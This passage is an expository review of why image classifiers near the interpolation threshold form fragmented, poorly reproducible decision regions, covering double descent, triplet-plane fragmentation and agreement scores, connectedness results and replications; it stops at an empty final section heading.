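# Instability of Learned Decision Boundaries near the Interpolation Threshold

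## Decision regions, interpolation and the peak in test error

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck" for a photograph. Classifiers learn from labeled examples, and a classifier with barely enough capacity to fit all of its examples tends to be unstable. If it is trained twice on the same data, the two copies will disagree about more inputs than two much smaller or two much larger classifiers would.

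Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They shrank the network to less than a sixth of its usual width, put wrong labels on 20% of the training photographs and trained for 4,000 passes through the data. They then trained a second copy with a different random seed (the number that fixes the network's starting weights) but the same photographs and labels. To compare the copies, they laid a plane through three training photographs in the space of pixel values and recorded the label each copy gave to points across it. At this width, the two copies often label the same point differently, whereas much narrower and much wider networks agree well from run to run. Error on new photographs also peaks at this width.

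A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values each, so its 3,072 numbers define a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A trained classifier gives every point in that space a label. A decision region is a connected set of points with the same label, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. One class can have many regions. For example, two patches of "frog" separated by a strip of "bird" count as two. The training examples constrain the labels only at their own points. The labels at all other points depend on the kind of model and the course of its training, so two trained copies of a model can disagree at many of them.

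A model's capacity is, loosely, the range of functions it can represent. The simplest measure is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. In ResNet-18, a single number k, the width, scales the whole network. The four blocks have k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, and the standard version has k = 64. The unstable copies above had k = 10.

A model interpolates its training set when it fits every example, including any with wrong labels, so that its training error is zero. Experimenters often add wrong labels on purpose, and the share of examples with a wrong label is called label noise. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) gave each example a fixed probability of getting a random incorrect label. They drew these labels once, before training, so the network was trained on the same wrong labels in every pass and could memorize them. Somepalli and colleagues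 followed this setup.

### Where the interpolation threshold lies

The interpolation threshold is the smallest capacity at which a given training procedure interpolates a given training set. For some models, it can be found by counting parameters and examples. Least-squares regression, for example, predicts a number as a weighted sum of features and picks the weights that minimize the total squared error. To fit n examples exactly, its p weights must satisfy n linear equations. These equations generally have no solution when p < n, exactly one when p = n (barring degenerate features), and infinitely many when p > n. The threshold is therefore at p = n.

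Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, tested this on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They used random Fourier features, which behave like a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values, so training the second layer is a least-squares problem. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model fitted its training data perfectly but had no predictive ability as a classifier.

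A classifier with K classes usually has K outputs, and under squared loss each example sets a target for every output, so fitting n examples exactly imposes nK conditions. Belkin and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits in ten classes, and the threshold appeared at 40,000 parameters, matching nK. With 784 pixels per digit, a network of H hidden units has 785H + 10(H + 1) parameters, which puts the threshold at about 50 hidden units. By the same arithmetic, a network would need about a billion parameters to reach the threshold on ImageNet, a dataset of roughly a million photographs in a thousand classes. That is more than many of the networks trained on ImageNet had when Belkin and colleagues wrote.

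That last figure is somewhat doubtful because most image classifiers, including those of Somepalli and colleagues, train on cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a low probability on the labeled class. Zero training error then requires only that the labeled class have the highest output for each example, not that all K outputs match exact values. Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022) therefore treat the location of the threshold under cross-entropy as a separate question in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*.

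For deep networks no count of parameters could be enough. Nakkiran and colleagues found that adding label noise moves the peak in test error toward larger networks, and so does data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and flipped versions of each image). Neither changes how many parameters a network of a given width has. They therefore defined capacity for a whole training procedure T, by which they mean everything that turns a dataset into a classifier: architecture, optimizer, number of steps and the rest. The effective model complexity of T is the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

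EMC(T) = the largest n for which T, run on n random examples, has average training error of at most ε.

The threshold is where EMC(T) equals the number of training examples. For random Fourier features, the EMC is simply the number of features. For a deep network, it also depends on the labels and the training time, which older measures such as VC dimension leave out.

Nakkiran and colleagues hypothesize that when the effective model complexity (EMC) is well below or well above the number of training samples n, any change to the training procedure that raises the EMC will lower test error. In a critical interval around n, such a change could lower or raise test error, so the hypothesis can be tested only outside that interval. They acknowledge that they do not fully understand what determines the interval's width. They also had no principled way to choose ε and used 0.1.

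This looseness matters for the opening case. With 20% label noise, the networks of Somepalli and colleagues reach zero training error only at widths k well above 10. But test error peaks at k = 10, where they fit most of the correctly labeled photographs and still miss some of the mislabeled ones. An ε of 0.1 lets a model miss a tenth of its training labels and still count as fitting them, so the mismatch may come mostly from how strictly one reads "zero". Still, the peak does not quite coincide with the exact fit in this network, as it does in least squares. It is safer to call the k = 10 network near-threshold, meaning that it interpolates or almost does, with little capacity to spare.

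### Double descent

The textbook account predicts that test error follows a U-shaped curve as model capacity grows. A model that is too small misses real structure in the data, a model that is too large fits chance patterns in the sample, and test error is lowest somewhere in between. Extending the curve to larger models often reveals double descent, in which test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then falls again.

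Belkin and colleagues named the curve and argued that it was general, showing it for random features, small neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, though Nakkiran and colleagues trace similar behavior back to work by Manfred Opper in 1995. Belkin and colleagues suggest that statisticians had mostly missed it because they worked with small fixed sets of features, or used regularization (penalties and other methods that keep a model from fitting its training data exactly), which flattens the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues then found the curve in the kinds of networks practitioners used in 2019: ResNets and plain convolutional networks on images, and Transformers on translation.

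The peak that Nakkiran and colleagues report is strongest with label noise. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the test error of their ResNets only levels off around the threshold, and this plateau becomes a peak as label noise increases. On CIFAR-100, the peak appears even with clean labels. They take this as a sign that random label errors are not essential, and that label noise is a proxy for any mismatch between the data and what the model can easily express. They support this with a thought experiment in which the wrong labels come from a deterministic rule too intricate for the network to learn. A perfect predictor would lose no accuracy, since it could undo the rule, but the network should show the same peak.

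Some of the early evidence has not held up well. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* measures the capacity of tree models by the number of leaves up to the threshold and by the number of trees after it. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) finds that in each of that paper's experiments with trees, boosting and linear regression, another aspect of the model changes exactly where the second descent begins, and that this change causes the descent. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) raises the same concern about the small MNIST network, because the second descent there starts at the point where Belkin and colleagues changed how they initialized the weights. But it also reports double descent on CIFAR data with one initialization scheme throughout. The objection does not apply to the ResNets of Nakkiran and colleagues, who kept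 their software's default initialization at every width.

Another criticism concerns the relevance of double descent. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear when researchers scale language models or vision transformers, and early stopping (ending training before the fit becomes exact) may be part of the reason. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect this, since a model that never gets near zero training error never gets near the threshold. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) adds that double descent is not unique to deep learning, and shows it in both a linear model and a ResNet-18.

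The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reports that theorists can derive the peak in test error rigorously for linear regression, random features and kernel methods. For nonlinear deep networks, it finds clear experimental evidence of the peak but no complete theory. Another review, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), warns that the test error curve doesn't mean larger models always do better, since its shape depends on the noise, signal strength, features, optimizer and regularization.

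### Reaching the threshold by width, training time or data

If the threshold is where the EMC matches the number of training examples, an experimenter can reach it by changing either one, and Nakkiran and colleagues did so in three ways.

Changing the width is the most familiar approach. They trained ResNet-18s of many widths for 4,000 passes through the training data and measured each one's test error. The opening case uses the same design.

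Training time can produce a peak in test error because a network fits more examples the longer it trains. On noisy labels, the test error of a large enough network falls, rises around when training error nears zero, and falls again if training continues. For a medium-sized network that only just fits its data by the end of training, test error falls and then rises, so it is better to stop early. For a network too small to fit its data, test error keeps falling for as long as it trains.

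The remaining way to reach the threshold is to change the number of training examples while keeping the model and procedure fixed. More data makes an exact fit harder, so a network that was well past the threshold can return to it. Adding data lowers test error overall but also shifts the peak toward larger models. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, these effects cancel over a range of widths, where four times as many examples bring no improvement. In a German-to-English translation task, the shift outweighs the overall improvement for some model sizes, where Transformers trained on 18,000 sentence pairs did worse than identical ones trained on 4,000.

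### Three meanings of instability

Writers on this subject use "unstable" for three different observations, and a model can show one without the others.

A single trained model may assign different labels to inputs that are close together. For example, a short move across the plane through three photographs can change the predicted label from "frog" to "bird" and back.

A network may label the same input differently when it is retrained on the same data with a new seed, which changes only the starting weights and the order of the examples. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) uses the word "churn" for disagreement between two trained models on the same test point, and notes that parallel execution on graphics processors also introduces randomness.

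The label may also change between training sets, when someone collects a fresh sample from the same source and trains again.

Instability over distance and instability between seeds can occur separately. A classifier could divide its input space into a thousand small regions and reproduce all of them on every run, or it could draw one smooth boundary whose position changes from run to run. Somepalli and colleagues found many small regions and poor agreement between seeds together near the threshold, but this is an experimental result and does not follow from the definitions.

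Statisticians describe changes between models with two terms. Bias is the gap between the truth and the average prediction of many trained models. Variance is how widely the individual predictions scatter around that average. If two models predict 6 and 14 where the truth is 10, their average is right, so the bias is zero, while the variance is 16. For squared error the two combine exactly:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise in the labels themselves.

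The classical U-shaped test error curve comes from assuming that variance only rises with capacity. As Zhao explains, double descent keeps the bias-variance identity but drops this assumption, so variance can rise steeply toward the interpolation threshold and fall beyond it.

Zhao averages over random training sets, as classical theory does, so the scatter is sampling variance. Holding the training set fixed and averaging over seeds gives seed variance instead. The proofs about least squares mostly concern sampling variance, whereas the disagreement between the two ResNets is seed variance. The ResNets also disagree in labels rather than numbers, and the exact identity does not apply to labels. Applying an explanation from the solvable models to the networks requires accounting for both differences.

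## How fragmentation and reproducibility are measured

Somepalli and colleagues compute two scores on planes that each pass through three photographs. The fragmentation score counts the separate single-label patches in a plane, and the reproducibility score measures how much two trained networks agree across the plane.

### Building a triplet plane

A triplet plane is the flat surface in pixel space that passes through three photographs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, chosen at random from the training set.

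To put coordinates on it, Somepalli and colleagues start from x₁ and use the directions to the other two photographs, v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₁. These are rarely at right angles, so they split v₂ into a part p that runs along v₁ and a remainder v₂ − p that is perpendicular to it. A point in the plane is then

x = x₁ + α·m·v₁ + β·(v₂ − p), with m = max(1, |v₁·v₂| / (v₁·v₁)).

The factor m is 1 unless the third photograph lies farther along v₁ than the second, in which case m stretches the plot to fit the third. When m = 1, the first photograph is at α = β = 0, the second is at α = 1 and β = 0, and the third is somewhere on the line β = 1. The published formula omits the starting point x₁ and the division by v₁·v₁. Without that division, α = 1 would generally not correspond to the second photograph.

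Both coordinates run from −0.1 to 1.1, so the slice is a rectangle with a narrow border around the photographs. The code that Somepalli and colleagues released uses 50 values of each coordinate, for a grid of 2,500 points. Every point is an image that a network can label, though not one that a camera would take. The point at the center of the triangle, for example, is an equal blend of the three photographs. Most points lie outside the triangle, where at least one photograph has a negative weight. When the third photograph lies between the other two along v₁, the triangle fills about 35% of the rectangle.

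### From a labeled grid to two scores

Suppose two networks label a small grid of 25 points as follows, with F for frog, B for bird and T for truck:

```
Network 1        Network 2

F F F B B        F F F B B
F F F B B        F F B B B
F F B B B        F F B B B
T F B B F        T F B B B
T T T B B        T T B B B
```

Two points are in the same region if they are joined by a path within the slice along which the label stays the same. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines regions this way for slices of any dimension. On a grid, the path moves between neighboring points. Network 1 has four regions: a large one for each class and a single frog point at the right edge. Network 2 has three regions.

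The fragmentation score of a network with trained parameters θ is the average of this count over triplets T:

F(θ) = average over T of (number of connected regions in the plane of T).

If Network 1 had six regions in a second plane, its score over the two planes would be 5. Somepalli and colleagues average over 1,000 triplets and find the regions with watershed, an image-processing method that divides a picture into connected areas.

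The reproducibility score of two networks with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ is

R(θ₁, θ₂) = average over T of (grid points where both give the same label) / (all grid points).

The example networks agree at 22 of the 25 points, so they score 22/25 = 0.88 on this plane. Somepalli and colleagues average the score over 500 triplets, which takes 1.25 million labels from each network. Neighboring points mostly share a label, so the labels are far from independent, and the precision of the score depends on the number of planes. If agreement varied from plane to plane with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average over 500 planes would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

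Each region adds one to the fragmentation count, whether it covers half the plane or a single grid point, but its effect on the reproducibility score depends on its area. Fifty one-point regions would raise a plane's count by 50, but if the other network lacked them, agreement would drop by only 2 percentage points. A large fall in reproducibility therefore means that two networks disagree over sizable areas.

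The fragmentation score also has a minimum, which depends on how one picks the photographs. A network that gives three photographs three different labels has at least three regions in their plane. With ten equally common classes and random triplets, the average number of different labels is 10 × (1 − 0.9³) = 2.71, so a network that fits its training labels can't score much below that. Somepalli and colleagues report counts for triplets from a single class too, where the minimum is one if the network labels all three correctly.

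### Why the planes pass through photographs

It would be simpler to slice input space at random, but most of that space is nearly featureless. Somepalli and colleagues prove this for smooth networks. Let f be one output of a network, between 0 and 1, on images with n pixel values between 0 and 1. Suppose that f changes gradually:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n)·‖x − y‖ for all images x and y.

An all-black and an all-white image are √n apart, so L = 5 means that the output needs at least a fifth of that distance to go from 0 to 1. Now choose every pixel value at random. By their lemma, f is within t of its median value with probability at least

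1 − L·exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality for high-dimensional cubes. If a set fills at least half the cube, all but a share exp(−2πε²)/(2πε) of the cube's points lie within a short distance ε of it. The images on which f is at or below its median form such a set. Since f changes gradually, it can't rise far above the median over that distance. Setting ε = t√n/L gives the bound for values above the median. The same argument covers values below it, and adding the two error terms gives the lemma.

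For CIFAR-10, n = 3,072. With L = 5, at least 99.98% of random-pixel images have an output within 0.1 of the median. With L = 10 the guarantee drops to about 92%, and from L = 25 upward the lemma guarantees nothing. This is a serious restriction because L has to bound the slope everywhere. At L = 25, the input must move a distance of at least 2.2 for the output to go from 0 to 1. In an ordinary image classifier, small adversarial changes (changes chosen to alter the label) often shift the output by nearly as much over a much shorter distance. The lemma shows why a smooth network should be almost constant over random inputs, but it probably doesn't cover most networks that people train.

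Somepalli and colleagues found nearly uniform labels in planes through images of random pixels. A DenseNet (a convolutional network) labeled all such images "bird", while a vision transformer labeled them "frog" or "automobile". Planes through photographs with shuffled pixels looked similar. A reproducibility score computed on such planes would mostly reflect which class each network assigns to noise. It would be high if both networks chose "bird" and near zero if one chose "frog" instead.

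Planes through photographs stay closer to the inputs where training shapes the model's predictions. Somepalli and colleagues took the idea from mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images. Its developers had found that decision boundaries also have structure between training examples.

But blends are still not photographs, so it is fair to ask whether agreement on them means anything for ordinary inputs. Somepalli and colleagues checked this with three trained copies of each of four networks. They measured agreement on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs and on 100,000 altered versions (flipped, cropped, rotated, blurred and so on), and compared it with agreement on the planes:

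| Network | Test photographs | Altered photographs | Triplet planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 (very wide ResNet) | 96.24% | 84.79% | 86.61% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.96% | 84.02% | 83.74% |
| Vision transformer | 86.94% | 78.44% | 75.13% |
| MLP-Mixer (no convolution or attention) | 82.55% | 69.89% | 66.51% |

All three measures rank the four networks in the same order. The sample is small, but the planes do seem to pick up something that also appears on photographs. Two copies of ResNet-18 disagree on about 4% of test photographs and 16% of plane points, so plane scores overstate how often retraining changes predictions on real images. Their sensitivity is still useful for telling similar networks apart. The two ResNets in the sample differ by 2.9 percentage points on the planes but only 0.3 on test photographs.

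### Errors in the scores

Somepalli and colleagues describe the reproducibility score as "intersection over union", a common measure of overlap, but their formula gives the share of points on which two networks agree. Intersection over union would treat each network's output as a set of point-and-label pairs and divide the number of shared pairs by the total number of distinct pairs. The example networks share 22 of 25 + 25 − 22 = 28 distinct pairs, which gives 0.79 instead of 0.88. An agreement of 83.74%, as for ResNet-18, would become roughly 72%. The two measures rise and fall together, so the choice hardly affects how networks rank, but the percentages aren't comparable with true intersection-over-union figures from other work.

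A more serious problem is that the score doesn't correct for chance. Suppose that two networks each label 90% of a plane "frog" and 10% "bird", and that they place the bird points independently. They will both choose frog on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of points and both choose bird on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82% although neither network's boundary has anything to do with the other's. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, removes this effect:

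kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 for these two networks. For the 25-point grids, chance agreement is 39% and kappa is 0.80. Differences in chance agreement could account for part of any difference in reproducibility between networks of different widths. Chance agreement is much higher for a width that tends to cover a plane with a single class than for one that tends to divide it evenly among three.

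The grid also causes errors. The spacing between neighboring points on a 50-by-50 grid is about 2.4% of the distance between the first two photographs (when m = 1), and the grid can miss anything narrower. The count is too low if the grid misses a thin isolated region or a thin strip of "bird" between two patches of "frog", and too high if it misses a thin bridge joining two frog patches. The count also depends on the rule for neighbors, since two patches that touch only at a corner are one region if diagonal steps count and two if they don't. A researcher can check for these errors by repeating the count on a finer grid. They matter less in comparisons that use the same triplets and grid throughout, unless one network has many more thin regions than another.

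### Regions that meet outside the plane

Even an exact count of the regions in a plane can be higher or lower than the number of decision regions in the full input space. It can be higher because two patches of "frog" that are separate in a triplet plane may join through the other 3,070 dimensions, just as a flat cut through both arms of a U-shaped pipe shows two discs although the pipe is one piece. It can be lower because the plane can miss some regions.

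In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) looked for paths between images along which the predicted label stays the same. They used CaffeNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs. Given two images with the same predicted label, their algorithm first tries the straight line between them. If the label changes along the line, the algorithm moves the midpoint by the smallest change that restores the label, then repeats the procedure on each half. They tried 1,000 pairs in each of three settings: two ordinary photographs, a photograph and an adversarially altered photograph from another class, and a photograph and altered random noise. The algorithm found a path every time. In one of their cross-sections, the straight line passes through four other regions, while a slightly bent path avoids them all. Someone who saw only that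 cross-section would conclude that the class region was disconnected.

*Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) also found that images with similar predictions are generally connected, and that in trained networks the connecting paths are nearly straight. The paper conjectures that high-dimensional geometry causes this connectedness and that it occurs even in untrained networks. If so, connectedness would be normal in high-dimensional spaces and weak evidence about what a network has learned.

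A path shows that two images are in one decision region, but the region could still have a hole, as a ring does. A region is simply connected if it is in one piece and every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested for this property by trying to fill loops with surfaces. They took four images with the same predicted label, joined them into a loop with the path method of Fawzi and colleagues, and stretched a surface across it by blending the four images. Wherever the surface failed a label check, they split it into four smaller patches and pushed any new corner with the wrong label back into the region. They accepted a patch if every checked point on it had the right label, or if its four corners did and its diameter was at most half a gray level per pixel,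 on a scale of 0 to 255.

They succeeded with all 6,000 loops, 1,000 for each of six ImageNet classifiers. The first, unsplit surface is the closest thing in this experiment to a triplet plane, and it usually failed. Only 6.5% of these surfaces passed for DenseNet-121, and 41.5% passed for Swin-T, a transformer with the highest pass rate of the six. Simple blends of same-label images therefore often crossed into other classes, even though a bent surface through the same loop stayed within the class for every loop tested, as far as the checks could detect.

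Swaminathan and Akgün also compared trained networks with randomly weighted, untrained ones on CIFAR-100. They filled all 2,000 loops in the trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in the untrained ones. An untrained network gives nearly every image the same label, so they had to shift its outputs to obtain several classes. Because of this change, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The 643 unfilled loops also don't prove that holes exist, because the procedure stops after a fixed number of splits.

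As a control, they ran the procedure on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was half a gray level or more, but it missed the hole when the radius was a quarter of a gray level or less. They also rechecked two finished surfaces more densely and found the wrong label at 6 of 8,450 points, all in patches that had passed because of their size. The evidence for simple connectedness is therefore limited to the loops they tried and the resolution of the test.

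Theorems relate the connectedness of decision regions to width, which here means the number of units in a layer, not the ResNet parameter k. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) proves that each class has at most one decision region if no layer is wider than the one before it, starting from the input. The theorem also requires full-rank weight matrices and an activation function that is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. The proof works backward from the output. The last-layer features that lead to a given label form a convex set, which is connected, and under these conditions the inputs that a layer maps into a connected set also form a connected set. A class can have disconnected regions if a hidden layer has just one more unit than the input has dimensions.

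ReLU, the activation in ResNet-18, outputs zero for every negative input, so it isn't strictly increasing. Nguyen and colleagues give a small ReLU network that meets the other conditions and still has a class in two pieces. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, prove a weaker result that covers ReLU. If no layer is wider than the input, every decision region extends to infinity, so no class can form an enclosed island. A class can still be in several pieces, including within the limited range of real pixel values. The width limit may not be much of a handicap in practice. On MNIST and two similar datasets, Beise and colleagues trained networks much narrower than the input to fit every training example.

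Neither theorem applies to the k = 10 ResNet. On CIFAR-10, the first block of ResNet-18 keeps the full 32-by-32 resolution, so each of its layers has 1,024k units, which exceeds the 3,072 inputs when k is at least 4. Even if the theorems did apply, they would not limit the fragmentation score, because a network effectively has only two inputs within a triplet plane, and almost any layer is wider than that.

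A high fragmentation score can therefore show that a network's label changes many times across blends of its training photographs, and more often than another network's on the same triplets and grid. This doesn't establish that a class has broken into many pieces in the full input space. Neither Fawzi and colleagues nor Swaminathan and Akgün set out to test networks at the interpolation threshold, so it remains open whether the many patches of a near-threshold model join up outside the plane.

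## What happens to decision regions as a network is widened

Most of the evidence comes from one experiment, a width sweep from k = 1 to k = 64 that included the k = 10 networks described earlier. Somepalli and colleagues trained one set of networks on clean labels and another with 20% label noise. Every network trained for 4,000 passes with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. The learning rate was only 0.0001, so that networks of very different sizes would all train stably. The researchers randomly cropped and flipped the training photographs and measured test error against correct labels.

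The number of parameters in the network grows roughly as k², because most weights link the channels of one layer to the channels of the next. A ResNet-18 has about 3,000 parameters at k = 1, 45,000 at k = 4, 275,000 at k = 10, 1.1 million at k = 20 and 11 million at k = 64.

### The sweep with wrong labels

At k = 1 the network is too small to fit the data. Its triplet planes contain few regions, the boundaries between them are smooth, and copies trained from different seeds agree well.

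At k = 4, test error reaches its first low point. The network has not yet fitted the wrong labels, which partly explains why it does well on new photographs, but it also misses many correct labels. Somepalli and colleagues show one plane through three correctly labeled photographs, in which the network gets only one of the three right and has low confidence everywhere. Regions are still few and agreement between seeds is high.

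Test error peaks at k = 10. The network now fits most of its training set, including all three photographs in that plane, but the plane has broken into many small regions. The fragmentation score peaks sharply around this width, and the reproducibility score drops. Planes through three photographs of the same class also break up.

By k = 20, much of the fragmentation is gone and the boundaries are smooth again. Somepalli and colleagues report high agreement between seeds for networks past the threshold in general, not for k = 20 specifically.

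At k = 64 the network is confident almost everywhere, its planes contain few regions, and retraining reproduces most of them. It fits nearly all of the wrong labels, more than the k = 10 network does, yet it has fewer regions. So the need to fit wrong labels can't by itself explain the extra regions at k = 10.

Somepalli and colleagues published the scores for each width only as curves. These show where agreement falls and recovers, but they are a poor basis for comparing the size of the drop with other work. The high agreement of the narrowest networks may partly be due to chance, which the reproducibility score doesn't correct for. Chance is a less likely explanation at k = 64, where the network fits nearly all its labels and most planes therefore contain more than one class.

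Widening beyond k = 64 seems to help a little more, since the very wide WideResNet-30 scored higher than ResNet-18 in the earlier comparison of four networks. WideResNet-30 also has more layers, so its width may not explain the whole difference.

Agreement between copies also collapses near k = 10 when the starting weights stay fixed and something about the data changes instead, but Somepalli and colleagues are unclear about what changed. They say in the main text that they randomized the sampling of the data, which suggests a fresh training set for each run. In the supplement, they head the same result "random data sampling" but describe it as the effect of the order of the data. Either way, the starting weights are not the only source of disagreement near the threshold. But if only the order changed, the experiment measured seed variance, and citing it as a measurement of sampling variance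 would be a mistake.

### The sweep with clean labels

When trained without wrong labels, the network fits all three photographs in the example plane with high confidence by k = 4, and the boundaries hardly change at greater widths. Its test error shows no double descent.

The averaged scores still show a weak version of the effect. The fragmentation score has a small peak near k = 7, and reproducibility dips too. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that the added variance is too small to produce a peak in test error.

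Deliberately corrupting labels makes the instability large, but a network that only just fits ordinary photographs has some of it too. Test error can also fall steadily while the boundaries between photographs become less reproducible, so a smooth test error curve does not guarantee stable regions.

The effect might be stronger on CIFAR-100, where test error can peak even with clean labels. The ResNet-18 experiment in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* uses that dataset, but it measures the loss and does not count decision regions.

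### The peak comes before the exact fit

With 20% label noise, test error peaks near k = 10, where the network still has not fitted some of the wrong labels. An exact fit may need a much wider network. In a similar sweep, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (Gamba, Englesson and colleagues, 2022) reports results for ResNet-18s of every width from 1 to 64 trained on CIFAR-10, also with 20% wrong labels, Adam, random shifts and flips, and 4,000 passes through the data. These networks first reached zero training error at width 18, which gives more than three times as many parameters as width 10.

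The figure of 18 may not carry over exactly to the networks of Somepalli and colleagues. Gamba and colleagues say in their main text that these ResNets used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, but they say in their appendix that they removed it. Still, they saw the same order of events in their own runs, with test error peaking at a smaller width than the first to give an exact fit.

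They suggest that the mismatch arises because width can only change in whole steps, which limits control over model size. That seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 10 and 18. Going from width 17 to width 18 increases the parameter count by only about 12%, so coarse steps might shift the peak by a width or two.

Data augmentation seems a more likely explanation, and Gamba and colleagues observe that the early peak occurs when it is used. They trained plain convolutional networks without augmentation, which reached zero training error at width 15, close to where test error peaked. However, these networks had a different architecture and optimizer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation. It is also unclear why augmentation would delay the exact fit more than it delays the peak.

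Part of the gap comes from how the threshold is defined. Nakkiran and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.1, so a network that fits every correct label and half of the wrong ones is already at the threshold. On this reading, the unstable zone begins when the network has memorized only some of the wrong labels, before training error reaches zero.

The clean sweep has a similar gap. Its fragmentation score peaks near k = 7, while Somepalli and colleagues find that exact fits begin at k = 10. In both sweeps, the planes are most fragmented while the network is still fitting the last of its difficult examples. Training error above zero therefore doesn't rule out that a network is near the threshold. A network that still gets a few percent of its training labels wrong may be in the middle of the unstable zone.

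### A replication with a different network

In *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024) repeated the region counts with a simpler network, which had four convolutional layers with k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, followed by a fully connected layer of 400 units. They varied k from 4 to 64, trained three networks from different random seeds at each width, and changed 10% of the CIFAR-10 training labels to a different class. Each network trained for 500 passes through the data, with an initial learning rate ten times that of Somepalli and colleagues. They counted regions in 500 planes, each through three photographs of the same class, and used the same planes for every network.

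The average number of regions rose to a peak near the threshold and then fell, closely following test error. The peak was higher with wrong labels than with clean ones. The architecture, noise level, learning rate and training length all differed from those in the original experiment, so the peak is probably not specific to one setup. However, both experiments used CIFAR-10, and Mouton and colleagues did not measure how well copies of a network trained from different seeds agree. Their replication therefore supports the finding about the number of regions, but the finding about reproducibility still depends on the original experiment.

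In this network, the peak occurs near the width at which the network begins to fit the noisy labels exactly. Mouton and colleagues treat k = 10 as the critical width, and all their networks wider than k = 11 fit the labels exactly. They describe no data augmentation, which is consistent with the suspicion that augmentation causes the gap between these two widths in the ResNets.

They also looked for fragmentation inside the network. They passed three photographs through the first few layers, laid a plane through the three resulting lists of activations, and ran points on that plane through the remaining layers. In all four convolutional layers, fragmentation peaked at widths similar to those where it peaked in the input space. The number of regions fell with each successive convolutional layer.

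Mouton and colleagues infer that the causes of fragmentation are spread through the whole network. The decline with depth is partly expected, because each additional layer between the plane and the output gives the network more ways to fold the boundary. If only the output layer remained, each class would occupy a single convex piece of the plane, so a ten-class network could produce at most ten regions. The peak's persistence in the later layers is more informative than the decline.

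Large weights can make a network's output change quickly, but Mouton and colleagues conclude that weight size alone doesn't explain the fragmentation. The overall size of each layer's weights (its Frobenius norm) changed smoothly with width, even at the peak. The average absolute weight did rise around the peak in the first two convolutional layers, but it rose for clean and noisy labels alike, although the networks trained on noisy labels were much more fragmented. Measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values gave almost the same result as measuring their size.

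### Region counts as a predictor of generalization

If networks with more regions tend to have higher test error, a region count might help to identify, without test data, networks that generalize badly. Mouton and colleagues tried this on PGDL (Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning), a benchmark of trained convolutional networks in eight tasks. For each task, a measure has to rank the networks by their generalization gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. The score is a form of mutual information that reflects how much can be learned about the gap from the measure once the training settings are known, and higher is better. Researchers can use four tasks to develop a measure and are supposed to run it on the other four only once.

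Besides the plain count, they tried two measures based on area. Foreign-region coverage is the share of the plane in regions that contain none of the three photographs. Foreign-class coverage is the share whose label matches none of the three. They compared these with three strong existing measures, including their own earlier "constrained margin", which is based on distances to the decision boundary.

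| Measure | Average, development tasks | Average, test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained margin | 29.46 | 27.26 |
| Foreign-class coverage | 19.96 | 25.94 |
| Foreign-region coverage | 19.74 | 25.90 |
| PCA Gi&Mi (response to perturbations) | 23.05 | 24.18 |
| DBI*LWM (internal representations) | 19.94 | 22.92 |
| Fragmentation (number of regions) | 15.87 | 17.01 |

Mouton and colleagues call the scores for all three of their measures competitive. That is fair for the two based on area, but the plain count of regions has the lowest average in both columns. This makes sense because the count ignores the size of the regions, and the area that the wrong class covers seems to matter more than the number of regions.

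The region count also ranks networks by generalization much better on some tasks than on others. On a scale from −1 for a reversed ranking to +1 for a perfect one, it scored 0.83 on one task and −0.23 on another, where networks with more regions tended to generalize slightly better. It averaged 0.54 on the four test tasks, compared with 0.66 for foreign-class coverage. Counts from hidden layers did worse on average. The relation between regions and test error is therefore much weaker across ordinary networks than along a width sweep, where only one setting changes.

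### How regions change during training

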